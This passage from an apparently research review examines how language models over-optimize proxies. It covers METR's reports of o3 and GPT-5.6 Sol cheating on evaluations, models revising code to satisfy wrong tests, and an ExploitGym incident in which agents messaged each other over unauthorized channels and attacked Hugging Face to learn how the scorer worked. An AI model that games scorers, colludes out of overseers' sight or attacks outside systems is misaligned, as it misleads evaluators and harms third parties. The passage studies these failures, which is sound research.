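The author may have caused only part of this gap. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones, so the judge inside the loop had apparently become more generous as the conversation went on. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both to misread the scoring guide in the same ways. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still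 too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

A loop can also do practical damage when its judge is faulty, whereas a single use of that judge would produce only one wrong score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated process that rewrote an agent's instructions to improve its score. The agent's job included pointing out missing tax clauses, but an error in the test data marked one of its correct warnings as a mistake. The process then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

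### Newer models and misleading feedback

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable test on newer models. In each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, which made both tests wrong. A model wrote a program, then revised it up to eight times, each time after seeing one test that the program had failed. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program still solved the original problem.

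OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 82.4% of the problems on the first attempt and 78.1% after eight revisions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68.9% to 51.2%, although it kept improving when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy a wrong test, then change it back when it next saw a correct one. Earlier feedback had already led one prime-checking program to treat 2 as not prime, and after another wrong test the model added a rule that 0 is prime.

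These failures may come more from trusting the tests than from a drive for a high score. Programmers also assume that their tests are right, and a model that sees its program fail may reasonably conclude that it misunderstood the problem. Most of the models failed most often by writing a program that solved a different problem from the one in the instructions. The models rarely wrote the wrong answer directly into their programs.

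The excess is clearer when an agent keeps optimizing a measurement. An earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, included in *SpecBench* (2026), had agents repeatedly revise code to score higher on an easy-to-run performance test. In 73.8% of the runs on programs for graphics processors, and 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm problems, the test score rose without any gain on the real task.

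Models can also overshoot a goal that calls for moderation. *BioBlue* (2025) tested language models on long tasks, some of which required keeping a quantity near a target. The models often behaved sensibly at first, then drifted towards maximizing a single measure without limit. This behavior is the opposite of mild optimization, and it developed during the task, without further training.

### Cheating on evaluations

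METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, has found models pursuing scores in ways nobody asked for. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) concentrates on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. On METR's general set of software tasks, o3 tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs, compared with over 30% on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it tried to cheat in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have done so more often on the research tasks because it could read the whole scoring program, though these tasks may also have been harder.

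o3 could recognize that cheating was not what the user wanted. After one attempt at cheating, METR asked it ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR described the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. The description was somewhat contrived, and METR acknowledges that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

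A year later, cheating had become common enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. METR (2026) calculated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by this rule. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities.

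The range shows how far a score can depart from the ability it is meant to measure, but not how hard the model searched for ways to cheat. Cheating on a few of the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot because few other results affect it. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, but noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

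### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

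Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce a passing answer to any task. But the agents had read a paper about the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the answers they already had would have passed. They spent the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and to make their answers look legitimate, which led to the attack.

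METR concludes that the agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal solutions. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that the agents gave this motive most often in their written reasoning. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for resources that the group could share. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

Of 533 agents that were already exchanging messages several hours before the attack, over 90% joined it, even though they recognized it was outside their assigned task. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would normally avoid. However, the agents that organized this work often recruited those with little budget left, which had less to lose. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help other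 agents.

This is the clearest case here of run-time effort going far beyond what the task required. The agents' extra work was useless even under the benchmark's own scoring and harmed an outside company. But the investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model known for its persistence, and according to Greenblatt, GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%.

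The conditions in which a model runs may also matter a great deal. Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This is the company's own figure, and the word "can" suggests a best case. If it is right, how much the same trained model pushes a proxy too far can vary widely with the instructions and tools around it.

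### Trained habits and fresh search

These cases show that a model with fixed weights can push a proxy too far. Because all of the models had a great deal of training before testing, the cases can't show that a mildly trained model would do the same. It is also hard to tell how much of the behaviour the models worked out at run time, because a habit learned in training can look like a new plan.

METR favours habit as the explanation for o3's cheating. The model received no reward for its scores on METR's tests, so METR takes the cheating as evidence that o3 had learned to cheat in training and carried this over to similar tasks. That would make the cheating similar to goal misgeneralization. One test gives this explanation some support. On a set of programming contest problems, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from its files, which contained none. A model that had examined its situation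 first would have had little reason to try this.

The Hugging Face incident has signs of both. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, so this way of communicating was not new. But the agents took their theory about the scorer from a paper on this benchmark and designed experiments to test it. Training may have given the agents a general tendency to look for whatever a scorer rewards, while they worked out the details as they went.

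One way to separate habit from search is to state a new proxy only in the prompt. Suppose a model is asked to write clear safety instructions and told that an automatic scorer will give more points for each different colour the text mentions, which training is unlikely to have rewarded. If the model fills the text with colours, and switches to animals when the prompt names animals instead, it is working out at run time what the score requires. If it keeps using tricks that suit programming tests, it is probably following a habit. Extra time to reason should also help a search more than a habit. Even if the model adapts to each new proxy, training may have taught it to pursue any score that a prompt mentions.

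To learn whether over-optimization of the proxy depends on long training, researchers would have to run the same test on copies of a model saved at different points during training. They would also have to check that each copy could do the task and carry out the exploit, since a weaker copy might fail to cheat only because it lacked the skill.

### The same test before and after reinforcement learning

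Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) come closest to combining these tests in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings, several of which state the proxy in the prompt. In one, a customer service agent has to share a link that customers can use to rate it, and the researchers measure whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones. In another, the prompt states that a particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question will score highest.

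In each of the four pairs of models compared, developers had made the second model from the first mainly by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often, depending on the pair. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. The training included many coding problems, so this difference fits the idea that much of the increase is habit.

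The same figures imply that much of the behaviour existed before the reinforcement learning. A rise of 170% means that the first model in the pair already exploited the settings 37% as often as the second, and a rise of 32% means 76% as often. The 76% comes from a pair whose first model had already learned to imitate reasoning models, and the highest figure among the other three pairs is 64%. Omitting the reinforcement learning would therefore have reduced the exploits without removing them. The earlier models might have cheated more if they had been more skilled, since they sometimes failed to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

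Giving models more time to reason had only a weak effect on how often they exploited the settings. All six models tested at both high and low reasoning effort did so more often at high effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models cheated at least as often with no written reasoning. Some exploits may therefore need little deliberation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did not settle whether the rate of exploitation rises smoothly or suddenly during training.

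In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, fine-tuned mainly on examples, cheated in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from the pretrained model, cheated in 13.9%. All of their training after pretraining differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a heavily trained commercial model, never cheated on the standard tasks, so heavy training doesn't by itself make a model cheat. But models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks, and Thaman suggests that their training suppresses cheating only when they can find an honest solution. The impossible tasks in the Hugging Face incident may have had a similar effect.

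*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of agents in simple grid worlds, concludes that reward hacking comes from optimizing a proxy with a capable model, not from specific training choices. But training choices may matter, because capable models vary widely in Thaman's benchmark and training that rewards cheating can spread it to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, one Qwen model's rate of hacking on a separate set of programming problems rose from 3% to 38% after imitation training and reinforcement learning on a task that allowed hacking.

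Chen and colleagues also repeated their test with wrong feedback on two smaller models at several stages of training. The table shows how much the share of problems solved changed between the first attempt and the eighth revision. It also gives the number of revisions that the researchers classified as hacking, where they reported it.

| Stage | R1-Distill 8B: change | R1-Distill 8B: hacks | Qwen3 8B: change | Qwen3 8B: hacks |
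| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | −17.3% | 61 | −10.3% | 229 |
| After learning to write programs in one attempt | −2.9% | not reported | −6.3% | not reported |
| After also learning to revise programs | −12.5% | 196 | −11.8% | 855 |
| Same, with wrong tests included in training | −5.1% | 119 | +6.1% | 85 |

The number of hacks more than tripled in both models between the first row and the third, but this count makes weak programmers look less prone to hacking. A revision counts as a hack only if the new program passes a wrong test as well as all the correct tests the model can be shown, and a better programmer will manage this more often. Measured by the change in problems solved, the damage from wrong feedback shrank after the first round of training and grew again after the second, so it did not simply increase with the amount of training.

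Of the training in these studies, the second round comes closest to testing mild training. It made one pass through the data, and the measured KL loss stayed below 0.0005. If that is an average per token, as is usual, the total is at most about 3 nats over the longest reply the models could write. Even so, the loss from wrong feedback roughly doubled in one model and quadrupled in the other. A similar training run that included wrong tests in the data reversed most of this increase in R1-Distill and all of it in Qwen3. However, the models had already been trained extensively, and following a wrong test is very different from pursuing a goal of one's own.
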